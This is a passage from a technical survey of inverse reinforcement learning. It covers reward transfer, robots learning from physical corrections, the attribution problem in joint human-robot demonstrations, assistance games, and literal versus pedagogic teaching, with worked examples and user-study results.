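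To choose an environment, the learner estimates how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour there would be to each possible change in the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would be most informative about changes its data has so far left uncertain. In a second test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose this way did as well with 20 trajectories as one that rotated through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach.

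Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations can reduce only part of the regret in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and only a different set of training environments can reduce it. In the experiments, the learner was given a measure of how reliably the demonstrator chose, which made reward learning easier. But the features were just labels for states and actions, which made it harder, because the learner had no information about what the reward depended on that could rule out shaping.

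Sampling error causes further losses. Most methods estimate the reward first and then plan as if it were exact. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any error in solving the original environment's equations then causes a proportional error in the new environment's values. Solving both sets of equations together removes this proportional effect, although errors from estimating the transitions remain. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with their analysis. Both approaches handle shaping by assuming a value in advance for the average reward in each state under a chosen policy.

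### Correcting a plan by hand

So far the demonstrations have ended before the planning began, but a robot arm that works beside someone can alternate between the two within a single task. Suppose it is carrying a mug to the table, and the person pushes the arm down because she thinks it is holding the mug too high. A conventional robot yields to the push, then returns to its original path when she lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about her reward.

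1. The robot plans the trajectory τ_r with the highest reward under its current weights θ.
2. It follows this trajectory like a soft spring, so that a person can push it aside.
3. When she pushes, the robot bends the planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes the result, τ_h, as the trajectory she wanted.
4. It updates the weights by θ ← θ + α(f(τ_h) − f(τ_r)), where f gives the feature counts and α sets the size of the step.
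5. It replans with the new weights and carries on.

The update has the same form as the MaxEnt gradient, but the corrected trajectory replaces the demonstrations and the planned trajectory replaces the model's average. Suppose the feature for closeness to the table has a count of 0.2 on the planned trajectory and 0.6 on the corrected one. With α = 0.5, its weight rises by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2.

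Because the robot learns a reward, a push can affect parts of the task that the person hasn't corrected. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two obstacles. After a person pushes the robot away from the first, its new plan also keeps further from the second.

To work in real time, the robot keeps a single estimate of θ, ignores possible future pushes and never acts to gather information. Losey and colleagues compared this shortcut with a slower method that tracks a probability for each reward. In a simple simulation, regret on a scale adjusted for comparison was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with the slower method.

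Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. Participants taught the robot three tasks: keeping the cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a conventional one. With the learning robot, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got the arm to move closer to the intended trajectory (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot. They did not find the learning robot more predictable than the conventional one.

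The robot's task was easier than it would be in a home because the researchers told participants what to teach and gave the robot the one relevant feature whose weight was wrong. With more features, a person can teach the robot something by accident. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it, and the robot may infer that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most with each push.

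A second study, with 12 people, compared the two kinds of update. When two weights were wrong, changing one at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only the weight for height was wrong, a robot that changed one weight at a time learned less about height but was less likely to wrongly change the weight for the cup's angle, which had been right from the start. The choice of update had no significant effect on how long or how hard people pushed.

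Neither update can help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot assumes that one of its possible rewards is right. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a hot stove and happens to lower it. A robot that has features only for height and tilt will learn that she likes the cup low, and its next plan may take the cup past the stove again, closer to the burners.

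## What goes wrong when the learner helps to produce the demonstration?

When a person acts alone, the demonstrated trajectory depends on her choices and on chance. In a joint demonstration it also depends on the robot's actions, and a learner that treats those actions as her choices will infer the wrong reward. The learner has to work out how much each agent contributed to what happened, which is a problem of attribution. This problem arises within a single episode, even if the person never changes her behaviour in response to the robot.

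### Pushing a tray

Suppose a robot and a person hold a tray and push it to one of two places, A or B. The robot always pushes towards A. The person pushes towards B in 90 per cent of trials and towards A in the rest. When they push in opposite directions, the tray goes the person's way 60 per cent of the time. It therefore ends up at B in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent of trials.

A learner that treats the end states as her free choices fits a reward that would make her choose B 54 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the reward for B must exceed the reward for A by ln(0.54/0.46) ≈ 0.16, so she appears almost indifferent.

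A learner that includes the robot's policy, as the causal entropy model does for any partner, calculates the likely outcome of each push. Let d be her reward for B minus her reward for A. Pushing towards B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and pushing towards A always leaves the tray at A, so the expected reward is 0.6d higher for a push towards B. She chooses that push 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.6d = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and d ≈ 3.66.

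A learner could also record her pushes but assume that they all succeed. It would infer 2.20, which is closer but still too low.

In the next table, her true preference stays at 3.66 and the robot's strength varies. She pushes towards B less often when the robot is stronger, because each push achieves less.

| Contests she wins | She pushes towards B | Tray ends at B | Preference inferred from end states |
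|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 97% | 3.66 |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 81% | 32% | −0.73 |
| 20% | 68% | 14% | −1.86 |

When she wins fewer than about 56 per cent of contests, the learner wrongly concludes that she prefers A, which is where the robot has been pushing. More trials don't help, because the robot pushes the same way every time and so its influence doesn't average out.

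The error can also hurt the person when the sign is right. Suppose bringing the tray to B takes extra work that reduces the reward by 1. A learner that has inferred 0.16 will leave the tray at A, and the person loses 2.66 each time.

To correct the error, the learner has to know how often her pushes win and assume that she knows this too. If she believes that they always win, a preference of only 2.20 is enough to make her push towards B 90 per cent of the time, and the answer of 3.66 is too high.

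Recording the pushes themselves also helps. With only the end states, the learner has to estimate how often she pushed toward B by dividing the share of trays that ended there by 0.6. If 61 of 100 trays reached B, less than one and a half standard errors above the expected 54, the estimate would exceed 100 per cent and no finite reward would fit.

### Effort, courtesy and missing options

Pushing against a robot is tiring, and the calculation so far has left this out. If the effort of each push towards B reduces her reward by 0.8, then 0.6d − 0.8 = 2.20 and her preference d is about 5.0. The learner can't tell from these trials whether she prefers B by 5.0 and finds pushing tiring, or prefers it by 3.66 and doesn't mind pushing.

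Testing the person with a different robot would distinguish the two explanations. If the robot were so strong that she won only 20 per cent of contests, she would push towards B in 55 per cent of trials if she were tired, and in 68 per cent under the other explanation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that every agent in a group follows a soft policy and treats its partners as part of its environment. They prove that watching an agent with one set of partners leaves the same shaping ambiguity as watching it in one environment. Watching it with two sets can determine its reward up to a constant, provided that the two sets change the transitions in sufficiently different ways.

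That is enough only if the agent is selfish. A person might sometimes push towards A out of courtesy, because her partner seems to want the tray there. Villin and Dimitrakakis model this by adding her partners' rewards, weighted by how much she cares about them, to her own. To recover her own reward up to a constant, the learner then has to observe each partner in two groups as well. One extra agent can be enough, since three agents can form three different pairs. The proofs assume that the agents know one another's rewards, which is more plausible for old colleagues than for a person and a new robot.

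A robot's move can also remove the choice that would have revealed the person's preference. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) gives an example in which a person and a robot have to deal with three bowls and one cup at a dishwasher. The person would much rather handle the cup, but the robot doesn't know this. If the robot reaches for the cup first, she can only pick up bowls. A learner that counts what she picks up will infer that she prefers bowls. Even a learner with the right model, which accounts for her lack of alternatives, will learn nothing about her preference.

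If the robot starts with a bowl instead, she takes the cup. Her choice shows the robot what she prefers, and the team's total reward is 3 points higher. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the robot a planning bonus for moves that leave the person an informative choice. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a similar bonus for robots whose actions influence what a person does next. But Zhao and colleagues' bonus did not significantly improve the team's performance in their main simulations.

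### Carrying a clothes hanger

*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) compares plain MaxEnt IRL with a method that models the two agents separately. A person and a robot arm carry a clothes hanger between three supports (a low peg and two points on a higher rail). The robot knows where the supports are, but not which one the person is heading for. It also has to learn how she likes to get there, for example whether she lowers the hanger before or after moving it sideways.

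The robot uses two reward functions. One is its estimate of the person's reward, a weighted sum of 26 features that describe where the hanger is relative to her goal, which way it faces and who is holding it. The other is the robot's own reward, which the researchers set by hand. The robot loses 1 if the person counteracts its action or the action changes nothing, and 0.33 if it does nothing when it could have helped. If it looks only one step ahead, it should therefore act when it is more than 67 per cent sure of what she wants, and otherwise wait.

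Each agent also has its own transition model:

P_h(s′ | s, g, a_h) = P(s′ | s, a_h, π_r(s, g))

P_r(s′ | s, g, a_r) = P(s′ | s, π_h(s, g), a_r).

Here g is the person's goal, a_h and a_r are the person's and the robot's actions, and π_h and π_r are their policies. P_h describes the world the person faces, including the robot's policy, which is where the 0.6 in the tray example comes from. P_r describes the world the robot faces, using the robot's prediction of the person.

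The method has two levels because the robot predicts a person who is herself predicting the robot. She might also be predicting the robot's prediction of her, and so on without end. Van der Spaa and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that she knows the robot's latest policy, which they acknowledge overestimates her knowledge. They mention that one could instead assume she expects the robot to act at random, but a person who trusted the robot so little would never rely on its help, and the robot would struggle to learn plans that require her to rely on it.

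After each episode, the robot updates its model in five steps:

1. It takes the support where the hanger ended up as the person's goal, and deletes any loops from the trajectory.
2. It puts its own latest policy into her transition model.
3. It adjusts her reward weights by one step along the MaxEnt gradient.
4. It computes her soft policy for every possible goal.
5. It puts these predictions into its own transition model and plans its response to each goal.

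Deleting loops corrects only roughly for the robot's mistakes. Suppose the robot pulls the hanger down, the person lifts it back up, and they then move it sideways. The trajectory visits the low position once and the high position twice, though the person never wanted to go low. The robot deletes the detour and learns only from the sideways move. But if the hanger doesn't return to an earlier state after a mistake, the mistake stays in the data. The tray trials contain no loops, so deleting loops would not change them.

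During an episode, the robot keeps a probability for each goal and updates it after every action. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the person lowers the hanger. If the model gives this action a probability of 0.8 when she is heading for the peg and 0.2 when she is heading for the rail, the probability of the peg rises to 0.8, and the robot has reason to help. The update also allows a 5 per cent chance at each step that she has changed her mind.

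### The plain MaxEnt baseline

The baseline uses the same features and starting weights but has only one reward function, which it learns from the trajectories and then acts on as if it were its own. Van der Spaa and colleagues say it is similar to the method Losey and colleagues used for physical corrections, except that the baseline doesn't update during an episode.

Because plain MaxEnt IRL has no place for a second agent, the baseline assumes that both agents always take the same or matching actions. Its transition model is

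P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_h = a, a_r = a).

In the tray example, this would mean that both agents push the same way and the tray always follows. The baseline could then explain the tray reaching B in 54 per cent of trials only by inferring a preference of 0.16, so it would make the naive error.

The baseline also has no model of the person for interpreting her actions. It estimates her goal by counting how often each goal has occurred in episodes that began at the same support and passed through the current state.

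### The user study

Van der Spaa and colleagues recruited 24 people, aged 19 to 77, most of whom had no experience with such robots. Each participant practised with the arm, including when it was programmed to head the wrong way. They then chose a route and agreed to follow it as closely as they could, whatever the robot did. This instruction made the data easier to interpret but discouraged participants from adapting to the robot as they otherwise might have.

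Every participant moved the hanger nine times with the two-level robot and nine times with an imitator, and half started with the imitator. The imitator repeats the last action it observed in the same state on a trip from the same support. If it has observed no such action, it stays passive and lets the person lead. The nine episodes covered all six trips between the supports, repeated two of them, and included one in which the person turned back halfway.

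The researchers counted a robot's action as correct if the hanger next arrived where the robot had started to take it, wrong if it arrived somewhere else, and passive if the robot waited. Over all the episodes, the two-level robot made no more wrong moves than either of the others. In most episodes, it also made at least as many correct moves as the imitator, and often considerably more.

The exception was episode 3, in which the imitator did better. It repeated the trip from episode 1 and was the only episode in which the person had the same goal as on the previous trip from that support. Copying is hard to improve on when the goal stays the same. Episode 4 shows a weakness of the measure. Many people passed close to one point on the rail on their way to the other, so the imitator was credited with a correct move for heading to the wrong support. The two-level robot waited to see where they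 were going, then guessed wrong once.

The plain MaxEnt baseline made more correct moves than the imitator in most episodes. But it also made more wrong moves in every episode except the eighth, when the person turned back. Its model covers every state from the start, so it acts in states where the imitator would not.

In questionnaires, participants found the task easier with the two-level robot than with the imitator (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported them better in going where they wanted (p = 0.007). They also trusted it more, thought it understood their preferences better and felt they had performed better with it, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.04. There was no significant difference in comfort, perceived effort or how fast the robot seemed to learn. These were one-tailed tests on twelve questions. A standard correction for that many questions would lower the significance threshold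 to about 0.004, and none of the five differences would meet it.

The force measurements did not show that the two-level robot saved effort. People generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, whether or not its actions were right. Van der Spaa and colleagues suggest that people disliked the robot's straight-line movements, and several participants seemed to want it to go faster.

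Even the two-level robot made attribution errors. People found the direct path from the peg to one of the rail points physically difficult, so they went through another position first. The robot's model treats the two paths as equally easy, so it counted the detour as evidence against a preference for the direct path. In the episode where the person turned back, the robot handled the change well at the time. But its later learning treated the final support as her goal from the start, so it counted the first half of the trip as part of her preferred way back.

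### Simulations with a wheel

The researchers also simulated a harder task, in which the two agents move a wheel between a rack and two stands. The task has 36 states, and the stands change position in every episode. One simulated person takes the shortest route and turns the wheel at the last moment. The other turns it early and makes a detour to carry it at a comfortable height. Van der Spaa and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each preference at each of two waiting penalties, 0.25 and 0.5. They also tested simulated people who do nothing on 20 per cent of steps.

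With people who always acted, the two-level robot settled on its final behaviour within four to eight episodes. At the lower penalty, it learned to wait only where the person revealed her goal. This took three episodes for the short route and up to six for the detour. The imitator ended up guessing there, and was wrong half the time.

The plain MaxEnt baseline learned more slowly. It eventually did as well as the imitator on the short route and slightly worse on the detour. Both the baseline and the two-level robot had trouble with one action in the detour, which suggests that the problem there came from the features rather than from either method.

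### One gap, several causes

The two-level robot did better than the baseline, but the two differ in so many ways that these results can't show how much of the gap comes from attribution.

In the user study, the baseline never worked with a person. The researchers instead calculated what it would have done at each point in the state sequences recorded with the two-level robot. They expect it would have registered slightly fewer wrong moves in live sessions, because a person who redirects the robot late can make a wrong move look correct. But a live baseline would also have learned from episodes that its own mistakes had disrupted, so using the relatively clean recordings may have made its results look better than they would have been live.

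The hanger task also rules out the worst attribution errors. In both of van der Spaa and colleagues' tasks, the person's action overrides the robot's whenever they disagree, so the hanger or wheel goes where she wants, whereas in the tray example the robot's action sometimes prevails. They say that the baseline should therefore learn the right states for each goal. They deleted loops for the baseline too, which removes many of the remaining traces of the robot's mistakes.

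The simulations suggest the same thing. On the short route, the baseline's remaining mistakes were wrong guesses at the point where the routes divide, like the imitator's. A better estimate of the person's reward wouldn't fix this, because at that point nobody watching could know where she was going. The baseline has no reason to wait because it has no penalty for wrong moves, whereas the two-level robot was planning to maximise the same score that the researchers used to compare them.

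The expected penalties explain much of the difference. With two equally likely goals, guessing incurs an average penalty of 0.5, while the lower penalty for waiting is 0.25. If the penalty for waiting is 0.5, the advantage disappears. Van der Spaa and colleagues report that when they raised it further, their own robot started to guess at random and did about as well as the imitator.

The baseline also used a lower learning rate than the two-level robot, 0.03 instead of 0.1, because higher rates made the baseline unstable. This probably explains part of the baseline's slow start. Van der Spaa and colleagues say that a better model of the person and a better estimate of her goal would improve the baseline but more or less turn it into their method.

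A cleaner test would give both robots the same goal estimates and penalties, and change only the transition model. It would also need a task in which the robot can sometimes overpower the person. The study is good evidence that a robot should keep track of what a person is trying to do and wait when it is unsure, but much weaker evidence about how badly MaxEnt IRL handles joint demonstrations.

### Two other comparisons

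Zhao and colleagues ran a MaxEnt baseline live in a pilot study with five people. Each participant controlled one of two robot arms on a screen, and a program controlled the other. Together they cleared away objects that differed in weight and fragility. The team's reward had one part for finishing the task, one for the program's preferences about which objects to handle and one for the person's.

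The MaxEnt baseline fitted a single reward to everything the pair did. Zhao and colleagues' methods were given the first two parts and had to infer only the person's part. The scores are for the last of three rounds.

| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Separate rewards, with a bonus for informative moves | 86% |
| Separate rewards, no bonus | 72% |
| MaxEnt IRL, one joint reward | 62% |
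| Method that assumes the person is teaching | 48% |

MaxEnt IRL did badly in the first round because it needs successful demonstrations to learn from, but it then improved. With five participants, the ten-point gap between it and the simpler of the new methods could easily be chance, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The new methods also started with more information. Still, MaxEnt IRL did better with real people than a method built on a more elaborate theory of their behavior.

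Mao and colleagues report a much larger gap in simulations. They compared their method, which models how the two agents influence each other, with an ordinary maximum likelihood method that ignores this influence. In a task where a robot and a simulated person share a space, the robot's final reward was −101 with the ordinary method and −21 with theirs. The robot's reward was −20 when both agents' true rewards were known.

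The −101 may partly reflect out-of-date data, because the ordinary method learned from demonstrations that the simulated person gave while the robot was still using its initial policy. The gaps were far smaller in two of the other three tasks. In the last task, where two agents try to hide a target from an adversary, the agents scored 13.1 with the ordinary method and 5.0 when all the rewards were known, which was supposed to be the upper limit. The scoring probably explains this. The researchers computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards, so a learner that misunderstood the adversary also faced a weaker one.

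### Letting the person choose for both

Another way to deal with attribution is to collect demonstrations in which the person decides what both agents do. The robot's actions are then evidence of what she wants, because she chose them.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) had the person and the robot switch roles. In their task, the person normally places three screws and the robot drills them. For the demonstrations, the robot placed the screws and 18 people drilled, to show when they wanted each screw drilled. The robot did not always place the screws in the order the person would have used, but it did so 88 per cent of the time.

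The researchers then sorted the demonstrations into types. Their algorithm describes each type by a table of how often one action follows another. For example, drilling follows one placement in three when someone places all three screws before any drilling, and every placement when each screw is drilled as soon as it is in place. The algorithm starts with random tables, assigns each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable, and recalculates the tables from the demonstrations assigned to them. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It found these two types, which the researchers called "safe" and "efficient". Its classifications agreed with an expert's 96.5 per cent of the time, but the problem was easy because there were only two clearly different strategies.

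The main test came a year later, in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). An industrial robot holds a box while a person refinishes its surface, and has to move and tilt the box into a position that suits the person. Fifteen people gave demonstrations by specifying the actions of both the person and the robot, and an algorithm sorted these into four types. The researchers inferred a reward for each type with Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method, not with MaxEnt IRL. The robot estimates a new person's type from their hand movements and begins to position the box once the estimate is certain enough.

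Another 36 people tried the task in three ways: directing the robot by voice, working with a robot that used the learned rewards, and working with one that used rewards an expert had written by hand. The researchers analysed data from 30 of them, excluding two who had left part of a questionnaire blank and four chosen at random to keep the groups equal.

| Condition | Average time | Standard deviation |
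|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards | 102.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Voice commands | 107.4 s | 33.0 s |
| Hand-written rewards | 111.4 s | 8.9 s |

The differences in average time were not significant. Times varied much less with either automatic robot than with voice commands, which is useful for scheduling in a factory. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they directed it themselves (p < 0.01). They also found the robot with learned rewards more responsive than the one with hand-written rewards (p = 0.01). Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to how the demonstrators were grouped, since the expert had used only their own final position, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

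The study shows that rewards learned from joint demonstrations can match an expert's. It doesn't show how much it helped to have the person choose the robot's actions, because no robot learned from demonstrations in which it had made its own choices. The approach also depends on people knowing what they want the robot to do. Several participants struggled to work out how to move the box into a comfortable position, and one said that rotating it was "not trivial". A later analysis by position found that the robot using what it had learned was significantly faster than voice commands at two of the four places where people stood. Voice commands were faster at a third, where a few simple movements were enough. Some participants preferred to stay in control, and they tended to be those who directed the robot quickly (r = −0.58 between time taken and preference for manual control).

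## What happens when the person demonstrates in order to teach?

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may take a longer route or repeat a step to make her wishes clearer. MaxEnt IRL assumes that she is only pursuing her reward, with some mistakes, so these demonstrations could help the robot or mislead it.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as an *assistance game*, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot act in a shared environment, and both their actions affect the next state. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_h, a_r; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ. Both know the starting probabilities for the state and θ, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both see the state, act, and then see what the other did. Neither is rewarded for teaching or learning as such, but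 the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for them both. The game also avoids a mistake that plain IRL can lead to. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should be getting coffee for her.

Learning from demonstrations is an assistance game with two phases, in which the person demonstrates and then the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it demonstration by an expert when she ignores the robot in the first phase and earns as much reward as she can. Her policy is then fixed, so the robot's best response is to infer θ from her actions and plan for the mean of its posterior over θ. The inference step is ordinary IRL. MaxEnt IRL is a variation that assumes a noisy expert instead of a perfect one.

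In some games, acting like an expert is not the person's best response to a robot that runs IRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Theorem 3).

### A sacrifice of 0.02

The proof reuses the example in which each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

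An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it estimates the mean of θ to be 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose that θ is 0.49.

| She makes | Value of her items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
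|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51.00 |

An expert would make two staples. By making one of each instead, the person loses 0.02 in immediate reward but raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1. The robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but much closer to the truth than the 0.25 it would infer from two staples.

Making two staples leads to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knew she was doing this would still respond to each demonstration the same way, so neither player has any reason to change.

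Theorem 3 proves that expert demonstrations can fall short, but not how often or by how much. Even in this example, teaching changes what the person does for only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ, and it raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. The person must also know how the robot will respond.

### Teaching a MaxEnt learner

Teaching can matter more when a demonstration can convey more information. Suppose a person demonstrates for ten steps and can spend each step in any of three places, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 per step. An expert spends all ten steps in the best place and earns 20. From this, MaxEnt IRL learns that this place is best, but it cannot rank the other two.

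With β = 1, MaxEnt IRL predicts that someone with these rewards will spend about 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9 steps in the three places. If she spends seven, two and one, it infers rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 (setting the worst place to zero), which are close to the true values. She earns only 16, but if the best place later becomes unavailable, the robot can go to the second best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulated teacher on this idea. It chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

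θ · f(τ) − η‖μ_θ − f(τ)‖²,

where f(τ) gives the trajectory's feature counts, μ_θ gives the counts that the robot would expect on average from someone with reward weights θ, and η sets the importance of communication. With η = 0 the teacher is an expert. With η = 2 it would choose seven, two and one in the example. The rule is a shortcut, because the exact best response would require computing the robot's regret for every possible demonstration.

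In their experiment, the simulated person steered a robot for half of the time steps, starting from the middle of a grid. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a known point on the grid. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and tested both expert and instructive demonstrations on each. The robot used MaxEnt IRL throughout.

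Instructive demonstrations did better than expert demonstrations on regret and on the two other measures described earlier (p < 0.0001 for each). In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. On the measures other than regret, teaching helped more with 3 features than with 10.

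So teaching helped the baseline, even though the robot still modeled the teacher as a noisy expert. But the teacher was a program that had access to the robot's features and algorithm, and the researchers had tuned η in advance.

A follow-up experiment varied the inverse temperature β that the robot assumed, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. In the example with three places, a robot that assumes β = 0 expects the person to divide her time equally whatever the rewards are, so it learns nothing from her. At a very high β, it expects her to spend all ten steps in the best place. It then expects the same demonstration for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 as for rewards of 2, 0 and 1, so she can't signal which is right. At values in between, it expects different divisions of her time for different rewards. A learner can therefore be easier to teach if it expects some mistakes, even from a teacher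 who makes none.

### Do people teach?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In the first experiment, 60 online participants moved across a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others earned one that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

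One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone who goes right and then up could at first be heading for either, but going up first makes the goal clear. For the two goals with such a choice, people who were showing took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. Some people who were showing also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model of teaching did not predict.

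The second experiment, with 58 people after exclusions, used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe, with a reward of 0, or dangerous, with a reward of −2, giving eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were showing someone else how to do it expected that person to learn from their route and then play on a different grid. They made detours over several safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. A model that chooses routes for how well they would inform an observer fitted this behaviour better than an ordinary planning model, even when the ordinary model allowed more random actions.

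The two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80), because detours over safe tiles lost no points. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when they lose nothing by it, while Theorem 3 concerns someone who gives up reward to teach. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on that case. In one of its experiments, people were asked to show how certain tiles worked, and they lost one point for every step and ten for landing on a dangerous tile. Again, the model that best predicted their behaviour was one in which the demonstrator plans around what an observer would infer.

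Ho and colleagues also gave the tile demonstrations to maximum likelihood IRL, a relative of MaxEnt IRL that models each action separately and wasn't designed for demonstrations meant to teach. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. This may be partly because the researchers did not allow positive weights on the coloured tiles. Someone who circles over safe orange tiles appears to enjoy them. Without this restriction, the algorithm could infer a positive weight for orange, and a robot planning with this reward might circle too.

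Human observers also learned more from showing. When Ho and colleagues played the demonstrations to new participants, the odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times as high if the demonstrator had been showing rather than just doing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, and it helped about equally in both cases.

### Which mistake costs more?

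A learner that assumes a person is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from her demonstrations, but the assumption may be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two mistakes a robot can make about whether a person is teaching. A *literal* person pursues her reward, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses demonstrations to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she does this.

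In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either surface, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not allowed, both people keep to the pavement.

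The robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is fine. A pedagogic robot gives a probability of 0, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. To see the effect of the mistakes, suppose that a later short cut across the grass is worth 4 if the grass is fine and −1 if it is not. The literal robot takes the short cut because it expects a value of 0.67 on average, while the pedagogic robot avoids it because it expects −1.

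| Person | Robot | Payoff if grass is fine | Payoff if off limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof has three steps:

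1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

A robot that takes a teacher's demonstration literally therefore never does worse than a robot that assumes a literal person is teaching. But step 2 is an assumption about people, and it can be false. For example, a literal robot may infer a person's reward less accurately if she circles over orange tiles than if she walks straight to the goal.

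The ranking also isn't enough to choose which robot to build, because the better choice depends on what share of people teach. With the payoffs in the table, the literal robot averages 1.5 whether or not the person teaches, while the pedagogic robot averages 2 with people who teach and 1 with people who don't. The pedagogic robot therefore does better on average if more than half of people teach.

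The literal robot did better with real people than the theory predicts. Milli and Dragan tested the literal and pedagogic robots on the tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, counting how often each picked the right reward function out of eight. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

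Part of the reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0 per cent of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who were just doing the task. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal robot's. Something else about real teachers must also have lowered its accuracy, and Milli and Dragan don't know what.

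Milli and Dragan also tried giving the pedagogic robot a better model of people, one that mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot inferred their rewards no more accurately. They explain how this can happen with a small example, restated here with the cup. Three people want the cup on the shelf; two of them reach up and one hesitates. Six want it on the table; four of them reach down and two hesitate. Model 1 has all these proportions right. Model 2 wrongly assumes that people who want the cup on the table hesitate two-thirds of the time.

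Model 1 gives the nine observed actions four times as much probability as Model 2 does. But when someone hesitates, a learner using Model 1 is undecided, while a learner using Model 2 favours the table by two to one. Two of the three people who hesitated did prefer the table, so the learner using Model 2 gives the nine true preferences a higher probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

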